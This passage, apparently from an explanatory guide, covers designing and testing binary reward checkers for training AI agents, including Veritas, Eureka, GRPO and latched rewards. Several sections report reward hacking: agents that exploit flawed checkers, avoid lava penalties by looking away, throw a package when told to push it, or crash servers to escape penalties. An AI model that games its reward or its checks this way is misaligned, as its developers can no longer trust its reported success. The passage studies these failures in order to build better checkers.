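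A more useful test is whether the condition concerns the result or the method. Someone who wants a mug put away would object to a cracked one, but not to a mug on its side or a drawer the robot closed with its elbow. The washing machine door is a harder case because some people leave it open to dry the drum. When reasonable people would disagree, the developer should say in the objective whether the condition applies, so that the model doesn't have to guess.

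### Returning runtime errors to the model

Even a good prompt can produce code that crashes. In the mug example, the model might call `after.is_closed("drawer")`, a method that does not exist. A script can run the function on a saved state, catch the error, add the error message to the prompt and request a new version. Veritas does this at most once per checker. It uses the new version only if it runs without errors, and otherwise keeps the original.

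This loop fixes only code that fails visibly. The function that accepted the empty drawer would run without any error, so finding its mistake takes a test with a known answer. (Veritas includes a simple one on some benchmarks, where it also asks for a new version if the checker accepts the untouched environment.)

Feeding errors back to the model can hide a mistake, because the model can make an error message disappear by catching the error and returning 0. A checker with a misspelled field name then rejects every attempt without crashing. Veritas runs this risk on τ²-bench, where its instructions tell the model to return false when a field is missing. It reduces the risk by requiring the model to confirm every field name in the initial database.

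### Veritas and its standing instructions

Zhang and colleagues built Veritas to study how much the instructions matter when the model stays the same. A *harness*, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, is the software that gives a model instructions and tools and runs its commands. Veritas combines an existing harness, OpenCode, with an evidence header, a library of domain rules, and nine principles for writing checkers.

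The evidence header opens the prompt and lists everything the checker will receive. It includes instructions for the model to base every test on that list and ignore any solution it may remember. If nothing on the list can show whether the agent met a requirement, the model should leave that requirement unchecked rather than make up a substitute.

The header also includes a rule that when comparing the environment before and after the attempt can settle a requirement, the checker must go by that comparison, regardless of what the agent said. For example, an agent can say it has cancelled a booking that is still in the database. The researchers added this rule after they saw generated checkers accept attempts in which the conversation contradicted the database.

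For example, in one τ²-bench task, a bank customer asks about a fee rebate, and the agent has to verify her identity, which leaves a record in the database. The researchers took a correct attempt and removed the call that creates the record. Unmodified OpenCode's checker accepted the altered attempt because the agent had asked for a date of birth and the customer had given one. The Veritas checker looked for the record, did not find it, and rejected the attempt.

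The rule library covers requirements that come from an organisation's policies and aren't stated in the task. The model searches its 19,603 entries like a folder of files and copies only the rules that apply. In another τ²-bench task, a silver member books a basic economy flight and wants to use her full free baggage allowance. Unmodified Claude Code saw that no basic economy booking in the database had any bags, concluded that the allowance was zero, and wrote a checker that rejected a correct booking with one bag. With the three additions, Claude Code found a rule that gives silver members two free bags in ordinary economy, and correctly reasoned that basic economy probably allows one fewer.

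The library probably helps more on τ²-bench than it would elsewhere, because 775 of its entries come from τ²-bench's own materials. These entries cover airlines and banking, and the rest concern finance and law. The airline rules are assertions from tasks outside the evaluation, and the banking entries are the titles of the benchmark's policy documents. A developer working in a new field would have to find or write an equivalent set of rules. The library is turned off when the checker cannot see the agent's messages and actions, so among the benchmarks below it is used only on τ²-bench.

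The nine principles are the same for every task. In shortened form, they are:

1. Work out what should happen from the task alone, since there is no reference answer.
2. Test the results that the task asks for, not the details of how an agent might produce them.
3. Reject attempts that do nothing, do only part of the task, do it wrongly, or pretend to have done it.
4. Accept correct attempts that differ in wording, order or format.
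5. Never write a checker that always passes or always fails, and never catch an error to hide a failed test.
6. Do not use the network, look for official answers, or copy remembered ones.
7. Cope with missing or malformed input, and always deliver a file.
8. Use the loosest comparison that still separates correct attempts from wrong ones.
9. Before finishing, confirm that the file is in the right place, loads, and contains the required function.

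The eighth principle is why the mug checker tests for a drawer opening of less than a centimetre. A test for exactly zero would reject a drawer that stopped a millimetre short of fully shut. The last two principles came from a search in which the researchers, or a model, proposed changes to Veritas and kept those that improved agreement with the official verdicts. Only four of the 32 rounds produced a change that was kept.

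### How well Veritas works

To isolate the effect of the harness, Zhang and colleagues ran the same model, GLM-5.2, in Veritas and in seven unmodified harnesses. They compared the resulting checkers with each benchmark's official one. The table gives Cohen's kappa, with missing verdicts counted as errors. TB-Science is a benchmark of scientific computing tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Unmodified OpenCode | Best unmodified harness | Worst unmodified harness |
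|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.787 | 0.563 | 0.726 (Claude Code) | 0.164 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.720 | 0.678 | 0.693 (pi) | 0.396 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 0.465 | 0.336 | 0.387 (Codex CLI) | −0.043 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 0.548 | 0.474 | 0.474 (OpenCode) | −0.201 |

Veritas came first on all four, but some of its leads are small. When the researchers ran unmodified Claude Code twice on τ²-bench, its kappa differed by 0.083 between the runs. Veritas leads it by only 0.061 there, so a repeat could reverse the order. The gain of 0.224 over unmodified OpenCode is much harder to attribute to chance, as is the gap between the best and worst harnesses. All the harnesses used the same model.

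Part of that gap comes from cases where no checker was produced. On Terminal-Bench, when the harness pi gave a verdict, it matched the official one more reliably than any other harness's did, with a kappa of 0.671. But pi gave no verdict for 67 of the 189 attempts, and its overall kappa was 0.048. Veritas left only 7 attempts without a verdict.

To find out what each addition contributes, the researchers removed them one at a time:

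| Version | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| All three additions | 0.787 | 0.741 |
| Without the evidence header | 0.726 | 0.579 |
| Without the rule library | 0.472 | 0.741 (library not in use) |
| Without the nine principles | 0.250 | 0.709 |
| None of the three | 0.563 | 0.678 |

(The SWE-bench figure for the full system comes from a different run than the 0.720 above.)

On τ²-bench, adding the header and library without the principles did much worse than adding nothing. The extra information led the model to write more tests, and these rejected more correct attempts. A prompt that includes policies and background material should therefore also include instructions against excessive strictness. On SWE-bench, the header mattered most, mainly because it helped the model deliver a working file. Without it, the number of attempts with no verdict rose from 15 to 46.

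The same additions gave mixed results in other harnesses, helping in five of eight cases across Codex CLI and Claude Code. They raised Claude Code's kappa on Terminal-Bench from 0.238 to 0.586, largely because Claude Code delivered more checkers, but lowered its kappa on τ²-bench from 0.726 to 0.688.

The researchers also compared Veritas with the harnesses provided by three other model developers. Veritas did better on all four benchmarks with Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With GPT-5.6-Sol, OpenAI's own Codex CLI did better on all three benchmarks where the two could be compared. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.6-Sol produced no checkers for the 47 banking tasks under Veritas and only two under Codex CLI.

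### Too strict, and sometimes too lenient

Most of the mistakes Veritas's checkers made were rejections of correct work. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the benchmark developers' reference solutions. The checkers also rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of the incomplete or damaged solutions that the official tests reject.

Zhang and colleagues found that harnesses other than Veritas sometimes produced checkers that rejected correct work because they relied on a guessed answer. In one task, an agent has to predict which positions in six protein sequences carry an unnamed feature. Qwen Code's checker computed its own answer from a rule fitted to the training examples, required an exact match, and rejected the reference solution because the rule was wrong. With the same model, Veritas produced a checker that tested only whether the answer had the right format and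 whether each position held a cysteine, the amino acid that carries the feature in every training example. This checker agreed with the official verdict on all seven attempts in the test.

But the six wrong attempts in that test had missing or damaged answer files. An agent that picked cysteines at random and wrote them in the right format would also pass the Veritas checker, and reinforcement learning could easily lead an agent to do this. Leaving a requirement unchecked avoids false rejections but allows false acceptances, which are hard to detect with a test set that has few plausible wrong answers. When the unchecked part is the main point of the task, as it is here, the developer should use another judge or leave the task out of training.

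Sometimes the model can avoid this choice by creating a case with a known answer. A TB-Science task asks for a program that finds damage in a metal plate from ultrasound signals, and the model has recordings only of the undamaged plate. Unmodified OpenCode's checker tested whether the program returned a point on the plate, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre. The Veritas checker altered the recordings to imitate damage at three chosen points and required the program to find each one to within three centimetres. The placeholder failed this test and the reference solution passed.

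The comparison has other weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues developed Veritas on the same τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks they report results on, so those scores may be too favourable. They added Terminal-Bench and TB-Science only after the design was final. The gains over unmodified OpenCode on those two benchmarks, 0.129 and 0.074, are better evidence that the method works on new tasks, though they come from only 33 and 39 tasks and a single run each. Most of the attempts were also constructed, for example by deleting a step from a correct solution, and real agents may fail in ways that are harder to detect. The researchers have not yet used the checkers to train or improve an agent.

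## Restricting the reward to 0 and 1

The mug prompt requires a function that returns 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise. Without that rule, a model might give half a point for each condition:

```python
return 0.5 * inside + 0.5 * closed
```

Because the drawer starts closed, a robot that never moves would earn 0.5, the same as a robot that puts the mug in the drawer but leaves it open. With a binary reward, both would earn 0.

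### Enforcing a binary output

A prompt for a binary output should also rule out partial credit. *Demo2Reward*, a method that automatically searches for better prompts for model judges, found a prompt that does this for a task in which a robot places a nut on a peg. The original prompt contained only the task's name and a request for an evaluation. Under the new prompt, given in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the judge must output "1" if the nut rests completely on the peg and "0" otherwise, and must ignore partial placements.

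Even with a clear prompt, a model may write code that returns something else, and converting the result can make matters worse. In Python, `bool(0.5)` is true, so it turns half a success into a full one. `bool("False")` is also true, because any non-empty text counts as true. The checker should therefore convert only a yes-or-no expression, as `int(inside and closed)` does, and the training code should reject any other value:

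```python
def reward(before, after):
    try:
        verdict = check(before, after)
        if verdict in (0, 1):      # True and False also pass this test
            return int(verdict)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return None                    # no verdict
```

This wrapper can't interrupt a checker that runs forever, so the checker also needs its own time limit.

### Crashes and timeouts

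When an attempt ends without a verdict, the right response depends on the cause:

| Cause | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It writes a program that never stops | Reward of 0 |
| The checker | It looks up a misspelled field name | No verdict; repair the checker before using the task again |
| The infrastructure | The server loses its connection | No verdict; leave the attempt out of training |

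*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trains language-model agents on long tasks using only a final reward of 0 or 1. Before comparing the attempts at a task with each other, it removes those that failed because of the server. If seven of eight attempts succeeded and the server failed during the eighth, counting the eighth as 0 would make it the only failure in the group, and training would discourage whatever the agent was doing when the server failed.

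The two kinds of failure are hard to separate completely, because an agent that can run any code can also crash the server. Training makes failed attempts less likely but leaves out attempts that crash the server, so a policy that often crashes it when about to fail avoids the penalty. Developers should track the share of attempts they discard and investigate if it rises during training.

Some training software already has a value for "no verdict". In Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, a reward function can return `None` when the reward does not apply to an attempt. If the only reward function returns `None`, a program may add up an empty set of rewards and get 0, the same as a failure, so developers should test this case.

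Timeouts need a separate decision, because an agent may finish the task and then keep working until its time runs out. Terminal-Bench runs its tests on whatever the agent left behind, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that 11.8% of the timed-out attempts graded this way pass. Giving every timeout 0 would have falsely rejected these attempts. If speed is part of the objective, though, a timeout should count as a failure even when the tests pass.

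Other faults produce a valid but wrong 0 or 1, so checking the output's format can't catch them. During the training of a coding model, settings on remote machines overrode the ones that some checkers relied on. This corrupted the verdicts on about 6–7% of samples, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026).

### What the agent maximises

If the agent receives a single payment at the end of each attempt, its return is 1 when the checker accepts and 0 when it rejects. The expected return is then

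E[return] = 1 × P(accepted) + 0 × P(rejected) = P(accepted)

Training for the highest expected return therefore means training for the highest chance of acceptance. That equals the chance of success only if the checker makes no mistakes. If p is the policy's true success rate, then

P(accepted) = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − true negative rate)

The hypothetical checker accepts 70% of successes and rejects 90% of failures, so a policy that succeeds 30% of the time has an expected return of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28.

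Discounting makes the agent favour fast success as well as frequent success. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 50 steps is worth 0.61 at the start, and one that arrives after 100 steps is worth 0.37. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time in 50 steps therefore scores 0.42, while one that succeeds 90% of the time in 100 steps scores 0.33. If reliability matters more than speed, γ should be 1 or very close to it.

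### Paying only once

In robot simulators, the checker often runs after every step, and a reward of 1 each time it accepts would reward the agent for the time it spends in a successful state. Suppose an attempt lasts 200 steps. One policy succeeds 90% of the time and reaches the goal with 50 steps left, so its total reward averages 45. Another succeeds only 50% of the time but reaches the goal with 100 steps left, so its total reward averages 50. Training would favour the less reliable policy. If the task continued after the first success, the agent would also gain by staying there instead of moving on.

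Paying only when the verdict changes from 0 to 1 stops the lingering but rewards repetition, because a robot could open and close the drawer over and over. A *latched* reward prevents both. Let S_t be 1 if the checker has accepted at any step up to step t, and 0 otherwise, with S_0 = 0. The reward at step t is

r_t = S_t − S_(t−1)

When these rewards are added up, all the intermediate terms cancel and leave S_T, the value at the last step, which is either 0 or 1. In the following example, a robot closes the drawer on the mug at step 3, reopens it at step 5 and closes it again at step 6:

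| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Pay at every accepted step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Pay at every change from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Latched reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*SEES* uses this formula and discards starting states that the checker already accepts. D4RL Kitchen, a robot benchmark, in effect has a latch for each of four goals. It gives one point for each newly completed goal and ends the attempt when none remain, as *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) explains. The return can be any whole number from 0 to 4, so it gives partial credit, but repeating a goal adds nothing.

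But a latch also lets the robot keep its reward if it later reopens the drawer and leaves it open. Running the checker only at the end of the attempt avoids this. Ending the attempt as soon as the checker accepts, as LIBERO does, leaves the robot no time to undo its work, but then no one finds out whether the success would have lasted.

A checker that runs at every step also has more chances to make a mistake, and a latch makes each false acceptance permanent. If the checker wrongly accepted each step with an independent probability of 0.1%, it would accept about 18% of failed 200-step attempts (1 − 0.999^200). Requiring the conditions to hold for a full second would filter out shorter errors.

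### What a binary reward makes easier

A binary reward is bounded, so even a faulty checker can return at most 1. A graded function that divides by the distance to a target can return an extremely large number when the distance is close to zero, and a few such attempts can disrupt training.

A binary reward also has no weights to tune. One reward function that Eureka generated for turning an object in a robot hand adds 0.5 times a rotation score to 0.3 times a distance score and subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for spinning too fast. The three terms contain four more constants, so a person or a search has to set seven numbers. A binary checker still needs thresholds, such as one centimetre for a closed drawer, but it doesn't need weights to trade distance against spin speed.

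Binary rewards are also comparable across tasks, because an average reward of 0.4 always means that the checker accepted 40% of attempts. Average rewards can therefore show which tasks are too easy or too hard for the current policy, although differences in checker accuracy can distort the comparison. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) uses rewards of 0 and 1 in every domain, even though it checks some answers with fixed rules, runs tests on code, and has a small model judge many science answers.

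### The cost when success is rare

A binary reward gives the agent no information until it succeeds. The problem is easy to quantify for *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common way to train language models. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm gives each attempt an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in the group fails, all the rewards equal the average, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. (Software usually adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

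If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains no success is (1 − p)^n:

| Success rate | No success in 16 attempts | No success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 5% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 0.1% |

At a success rate of 1%, a training step with 64 groups of 16 attempts gets no signal from about 54 or 55 of its groups. A group would need 69 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success. The same problem occurs at a success rate of 99%, where 85.1% of groups of 16 contain no failure and the policy learns nothing from them.

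A rare success has a large effect. In a group with one success and 15 failures, the success has an advantage of about 3.87 and each failure has one of about −0.26. If the checker wrongly accepted that one attempt, the mistake has the same large effect.

Some researchers conclude that rewards should be graded whenever possible. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training language models, describes binary rewards as a repeated cause of stalled training and recommends continuous ones. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to verify factual claims, warns more narrowly that learning will stall on any task with several required parts if the model cannot yet produce all of them in one attempt.

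SEVA's solution also shows a potential drawback of graded credit. Under its reward, good reasoning with the wrong final label scores 0.63, while poor reasoning with the correct label scores 0.28. This makes sense if the developers want to discourage lucky guesses. If they want correct labels, however, the reward is higher for a failure than for a success.

Graded credit may add little once a model succeeds fairly often. *VERIFY-RL* (2026), which trains models on calculus problems, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for an answer in the right format. Adding bonuses for naming the right rule, using the solutions to smaller problems and completing intermediate steps improved the results by only 1.0 point in total.

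The difference is much larger for robot policies trained from scratch. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill simulator. The average success rate was 0.17 with only the benchmark's binary success test as the reward, 0.74 with graded rewards written by people, and 0.87 with graded rewards from Eureka.

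### Eureka's search for a graded reward

Ma and colleagues built Eureka to automate the trial and error that people go through when they write graded rewards. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the environment's source code that define its state and actions. The search then repeats these steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each function that runs.
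3. A separate *fitness function* scores the policies.
4. A script summarises how the best function's components and the fitness score changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 new versions of that function.

Each search has five rounds, so it can take 80 training runs. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per environment, so each environment could take up to 400 runs. GPT-4 uses the summary in step 4 to decide which component to change. For example, the policy can't learn from a component that stays constant throughout training. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores, the average normalised result on one of their two benchmarks fell by 28.6%.

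Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of 29 tasks (83%), which covered ten types of robot. The average normalised improvement was 52%. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen when trained in stages with a reward from Eureka.

Eureka took its fitness function from the benchmarks, and on 20 of the 29 tasks that function was a binary success checker. Eureka trained each policy on a graded reward, then used the checker to choose which reward to keep. A developer with a new task and no benchmark would have to supply the checker, perhaps by having a language model write it. If the checker wrongly accepted some failures, the search could select a reward because it led to those failures.

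When no fitness function exists, human feedback can replace it. In one experiment, people watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and GPT-4 used their descriptions to revise the reward. Most of the 20 people who later compared videos preferred the result to the one from Eureka's original search, even though the humanoid ran a little more slowly.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relied on people in a similar way, but without the large search. Its system runs each generated function to find coding errors, which reduced the share of faulty functions from 10% to almost zero. A user then watches the trained policy and comments on it. When a four-legged robot learned to "lie down" on its back, a comment about which way its torso should face was enough to correct the reward. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written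 ones or better.

### Measuring progress instead of writing the whole reward

A language model can often identify progress on a task without being able to determine how much to reward it. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 Turbo to write short functions that measure progress on each part of a task, such as how close a hand is to a cup's handle and how far the cup has turned. The paper's method, ProgressCounts, divides the functions' possible values into bins and counts how often the policy has visited each one. It adds a bonus proportional to 1/√c to the benchmark's success reward, where c is the number of visits. The bonus for the hundredth visit to a bin is therefore a tenth of the bonus for the first, so the policy gains little by returning to the same partial success.

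On 20 tasks with two robot hands, ProgressCounts reached an average success rate of 0.59. Rewarding the policy directly for progress, using the same functions, gave an average of 0.45. The largest gaps were on a kettle task (0.83 against 0.00) and a bottle cap task (0.94 against 0.04), but direct reward did better on five tasks. The results for individual tasks are uncertain because direct reward had only one training run per task, compared with five for ProgressCounts. ProgressCounts also did slightly better than Eureka, with four training runs per search instead of 80.

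Another way to use a progress function is to pay for changes in it. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, call their system PRM4RL. If Φ(s) is the progress in state s, the reward for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus if s′ meets the success conditions

With γ = 1, a robot earns 0.3 when it moves the mug closer to the drawer and raises Φ from 0.2 to 0.5, and loses 0.3 when it moves the mug back, so going back and forth earns nothing. The latched reward works the same way, except that S can never fall.

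PRM4RL relies on a theorem that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is the progress function, leaves the best policy unchanged even if Φ is poor. The theorem needs care when attempts have a time limit, because with γ = 1 the progress terms add up to the final progress minus the initial progress, so a policy that fails close to the goal earns more than one that fails far from it. Setting Φ to zero at the end of every attempt removes this extra reward. On two of the hardest tasks tested, PRM4RL succeeded almost every time, while the methods it was compared with succeeded less than 15% of the time.

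### Keeping only the sign

Language models are often poor at choosing the sizes of rewards. For the game Minecraft, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, let GPT-4 decide only whether a reward should be positive, negative or zero. GPT-4 writes one function for final outcomes, such as finding a diamond or dying, and another for intermediate progress. The system keeps only their signs:

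R = 1 × sgn(final outcome) + 0.1 × sgn(progress)

The reward always stays between −1.1 and 1.1, and GPT-4 has no weights to set. But small rewards can add up. An agent that gets 0.1 at every step collects as much in ten steps as it would from succeeding once, and the diamond-finding task allows up to 60,000 steps. Even with γ = 0.99, an endless series of these rewards has a discounted sum of 10.

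An early version of the reward function gave the agent a reward for moving, and it learned to walk back and forth. GPT-4 changed the function to reward reaching new locations. A later version penalised the agent when lava was in view, and it learned to look up or down to keep the lava off the screen. GPT-4 then limited how far the agent could tilt its view. The final system obtained a diamond in 36.5% of attempts at the full task, but these repairs show that limiting the size of each reward does not stop an agent from exploiting them.

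### Separating completion from guidance

*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write two functions for each skill in a survival game. `done` tests whether the agent has completed the skill, and `reward` trains the agent. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 when `done` returns true. The model can also add a little guidance. For making a stone pickaxe, the published example adds 0.01 times the distance the agent has moved towards the crafting table, and subtracts the same amount if it moves away. The guidance can't make a failed attempt count as a completed skill.

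A completion test can still miss damage that matters later. For example, an agent might collect iron but end up badly hurt next to an enemy. SCALAR deals with this by training skills in sequence and counting rewards from later skills towards earlier ones. Collecting iron recklessly then earns less reward, because the agent often dies before it can use the iron.

SCALAR also reduces the sparsity problem by saving the game where a new skill begins. Without these saved states, the agent had to repeat everything that came before, so almost none of the training time went to the two deepest skills. Frequent resets to the saved states raised that share to over 60%.

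In Craftax-Classic, SCALAR collected a diamond in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 46.9% for the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. Separating the two functions explains only part of this gain. The ordinary methods also trained on achievements irrelevant to diamonds, and SCALAR's success rate fell to 67.3% without the step that corrects the model's description of each skill.

### Graded design in 2026

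Researchers still use graded rewards for robot control, where an untrained policy may never succeed by chance. Newer systems mostly improve on how earlier ones search for or revise these rewards. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a tree search that can return to earlier ideas, whereas Eureka revises only the latest best function. They report better results than Eureka across 17 tasks, but their method, like Eureka's, still needs an outside measure of success.

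When a checker's verdicts give a language model no training signal, graded credit can temporarily replace them. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a second model's scores for individual reasoning steps only in those cases. Training on the step scores alone raised those scores quickly but hardly changed the share of correct answers, whereas with VeriGate the two rose together.

A binary reward is therefore a reasonable default when the policy already succeeds in at least a few percent of attempts. If it succeeds less often, developers can start attempts closer to the goal or add a graded reward, preferably one that the policy can't increase by going back and forth. In either case, developers should use a separate binary checker to test whether the policy has learned the task.

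### Does a binary reward prevent reward hacking?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when a program checks the answer, there is no flawed reward model for the agent to hack. It makes an exception for incorrect solutions that pass the check. The argument therefore holds only for a checker that never accepts an incorrect solution.

A binary reward prevents one kind of hacking, in which the agent collects partial credit without completing the task. In the messaging task from EnvScaler, one of the nine checks passes before the agent does anything. An agent that does nothing therefore earns at least 1/9 if the reward is the share of checks that pass, but 0 if all nine must pass. Agentica and Together AI used an all-or-nothing reward to train DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a model that writes code. According to *Open, Compact Code Generator*, the model earned a reward only if its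 program passed all 15 of a problem's hardest tests within 6 to 12 seconds, so a program that only returned memorised answers to a few tests would earn nothing.

But a program that passed all 15 tests by some trick would earn the same full reward as a correct one. Under the earlier formula, a failure that the checker always accepts has an expected return of 1, and no correct solution can earn more. Training can then move towards the trick, as it did in an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), where acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

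A binary test can also judge the result accurately but miss part of the instruction. In one task Lee and colleagues studied, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. The benchmark's binary test only measured whether the humanoid achieved the task's goal. Eureka produced a policy that threw the package to the goal, which passes the test but breaks the instructions to push and to maintain contact.

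Lee and colleagues' own system, Reward Design Agent (RDA), has GPT-5 watch videos of the trained policy and revise the reward. Early in its search, RDA produced a policy that succeeded in every test attempt by leaning its torso against the package. GPT-4.1, which rated how well the videos matched the instruction, gave this policy an average of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. After further revisions to the reward, the policy still succeeded every time and its rating rose to 0.68.

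Throwing is a clearer violation than leaning, because the instruction did not mention hands and a humanoid that leans on a package maintains contact with it. GPT-5 added the requirement to use both hands when it divided the task into steps. Part of the improvement in the rating may therefore reflect a preference that the two models share rather than the instruction itself.

A binary checker could have detected the throw. It would need to record, at every step, whether the humanoid was touching the package while the package moved, and return 1 only if the package reached the goal without a break in contact. If the developer wanted the humanoid to use its hands, they would have to include that in the objective too.

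## Testing and correcting a checker before training

Testing the package checker on one recording of a throw would have exposed its gap before any policy trained on it. Each test uses an attempt, or just a saved state, for which the developer already knows the correct result. Most tests take seconds, so a script can run them on every checker a model writes and return the failures to the model for correction.

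### Six tests in order of cost

The table applies six tests to the mug task, starting with the cheapest.

| Test | In the mug task | Right verdict | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function runs | Any saved state | 0 or 1, without an error | An invented method, wrong arguments |
| The starting state fails | The mug is on the counter and the drawer is closed | 0 | Conditions that already hold |
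| Doing nothing fails | The robot stands still until time runs out | 0 | Conditions that come true by themselves |
| A known solution passes | A scripted robot puts the mug in the drawer and closes it | 1 | Misspelled names, thresholds that are too tight |
| Near misses fail | The mug is in an open drawer; a cracked mug is in a closed one | 0 | Missing conditions |
| A different valid solution passes | The mug lies on its side; the robot closes the drawer with its elbow | 1 | Added requirements |

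A useful set of tests includes some cases where the right verdict is 0 and some where it is 1. Otherwise, a function that always returns the same verdict could pass every test.

In *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation*, Perez, Proux and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write reward functions for a robot arm. They automated the first test by returning runtime errors to the model. Once a function ran, the model also wrote a functional test for it. If the model misread the objective when writing the function, its test can contain the same mistake.

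A checker can easily pass the starting-state test for the wrong reason. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), a model reads a bug report and writes scripts that should fail on the buggy code and pass on the fixed code. But a script with a typo also fails on the buggy code. The system therefore requires each script to use names that appear in the bug report, and gives less weight to scripts that test only for the absence of something. When it rejects a script, it gives the model the reason and prompts it for a new version.

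The checker needs a separate test with an agent that does nothing, because an environment can change without the agent. An unstable object may fall over, or a scheduled payment may go through. Zhou and colleagues found that 40% of the airline tasks in the benchmark Tau-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, counted as successes when the agent took no action, and removed them from their experiments. Such a result doesn't always mean the checker is faulty, because the right outcome may be an unchanged database, for example when a customer asks for a refund that the airline's policy forbids. The checker then needs other evidence, such as what the agent told the customer, to distinguish a correct refusal from inaction.

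*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) generates training environments. It compares an agent that does nothing with one that follows the best possible plan and one that greedily picks whatever looks best. It runs each agent twice from a fresh start, which can expose environments that change on every reset, a common fault in the recreated websites.

Testing a checker on a known solution takes more work because someone has to write the solution. *Envs-FORGE* (2026), which generates command-line tasks, has a model write the solution together with the instruction and the tests. A task enters training only if its solution earns a reward of 1.

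The last test is the hardest to automate, because it needs a solution that the checker's writer did not think of. Real attempts are a good source of such solutions. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains a model to find counterexamples in mathematics, using a separate checker that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for each theorem. One of the researchers judged 177 of the trained model's answers, 101 that the checkers had accepted and 76 that they had rejected, and found no wrong verdict caused by a faulty checker. The researcher judged the verdicts rather than the code because the checkers use shortcuts that are incomplete in theory but work on the answers that occur in practice.

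The audit found no faulty acceptances among the 101 it examined, but the true rate could still be about 3%. It covered only theorems for which the checker had already accepted a known counterexample, and about two thirds of the 3,506 training problems had no such confirmed example.

### Self-Challenging Agents

Zhou and colleagues made three of these tests part of the definition of a task. In their system, Self-Challenging Agents, one language model plays two roles. As the *challenger*, it explores an environment through its tools and then writes a task in a format called *Code-as-Task*, which has four parts:

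- an instruction in ordinary language;
- a verification function that returns true or false;
- an example solution, written as code that calls the tools;
- three failure cases, also written as code, that each get something wrong.

As the *executor*, the model attempts the task and earns 1 or 0 from the verification function.

In one task, a customer wants to return a skateboard and get the refund through PayPal. The function looks up the order and tests whether the returned item and the payment method are correct. The failure cases are supposed to be near misses, and the prompts give examples such as exchanging an item for the wrong replacement, using the wrong payment method, and cancelling a flight reservation instead of changing it.

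A script then resets the database and checks that all the code runs, that the solution passes, and that none of the failure cases pass. If any check fails, the script sends the error back to the challenger, which revises the task.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in both roles. It generated 800 tasks and made 12,000 attempts. The researchers then trained it on the attempts that scored 1 and tested it on existing benchmark tasks in four environments. They compared it with PAE, in which the same model writes tasks without exploring first and judges the attempts itself. The table gives success rates in percent.

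| Environment | What the generated checker does | Before training | PAE | Self-Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Compares the final answer with a stored one | 20.3 | 27.6 | 31.8 |
| Web browsing | Compares the final answer with a stored one | 16.2 | 14.0 | 44.9 |
| Retail | Queries the database | 8.9 | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| Airline | Queries the database | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Average | | 12.0 | 12.9 | 23.5 |

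The average nearly doubled, but most of the gain came from the two environments where the checker only compares answers. Where the model had to write a real checking program, the success rate rose by 4.1 and 1.7 points. The 1.7-point gain was in the airline environment, where the scores correspond to 3 and 5 successes in 120 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the larger Llama-3.1-70B attempt the generated tasks and trained the small model on all of the larger model's attempts, including the failures. Without checkers to select the training attempts, the lead over PAE shrank from 10.6 points to 2.1. Part of the 10.6-point lead therefore probably came from better verdicts, although the two methods also generate different tasks.

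### What each filter removes

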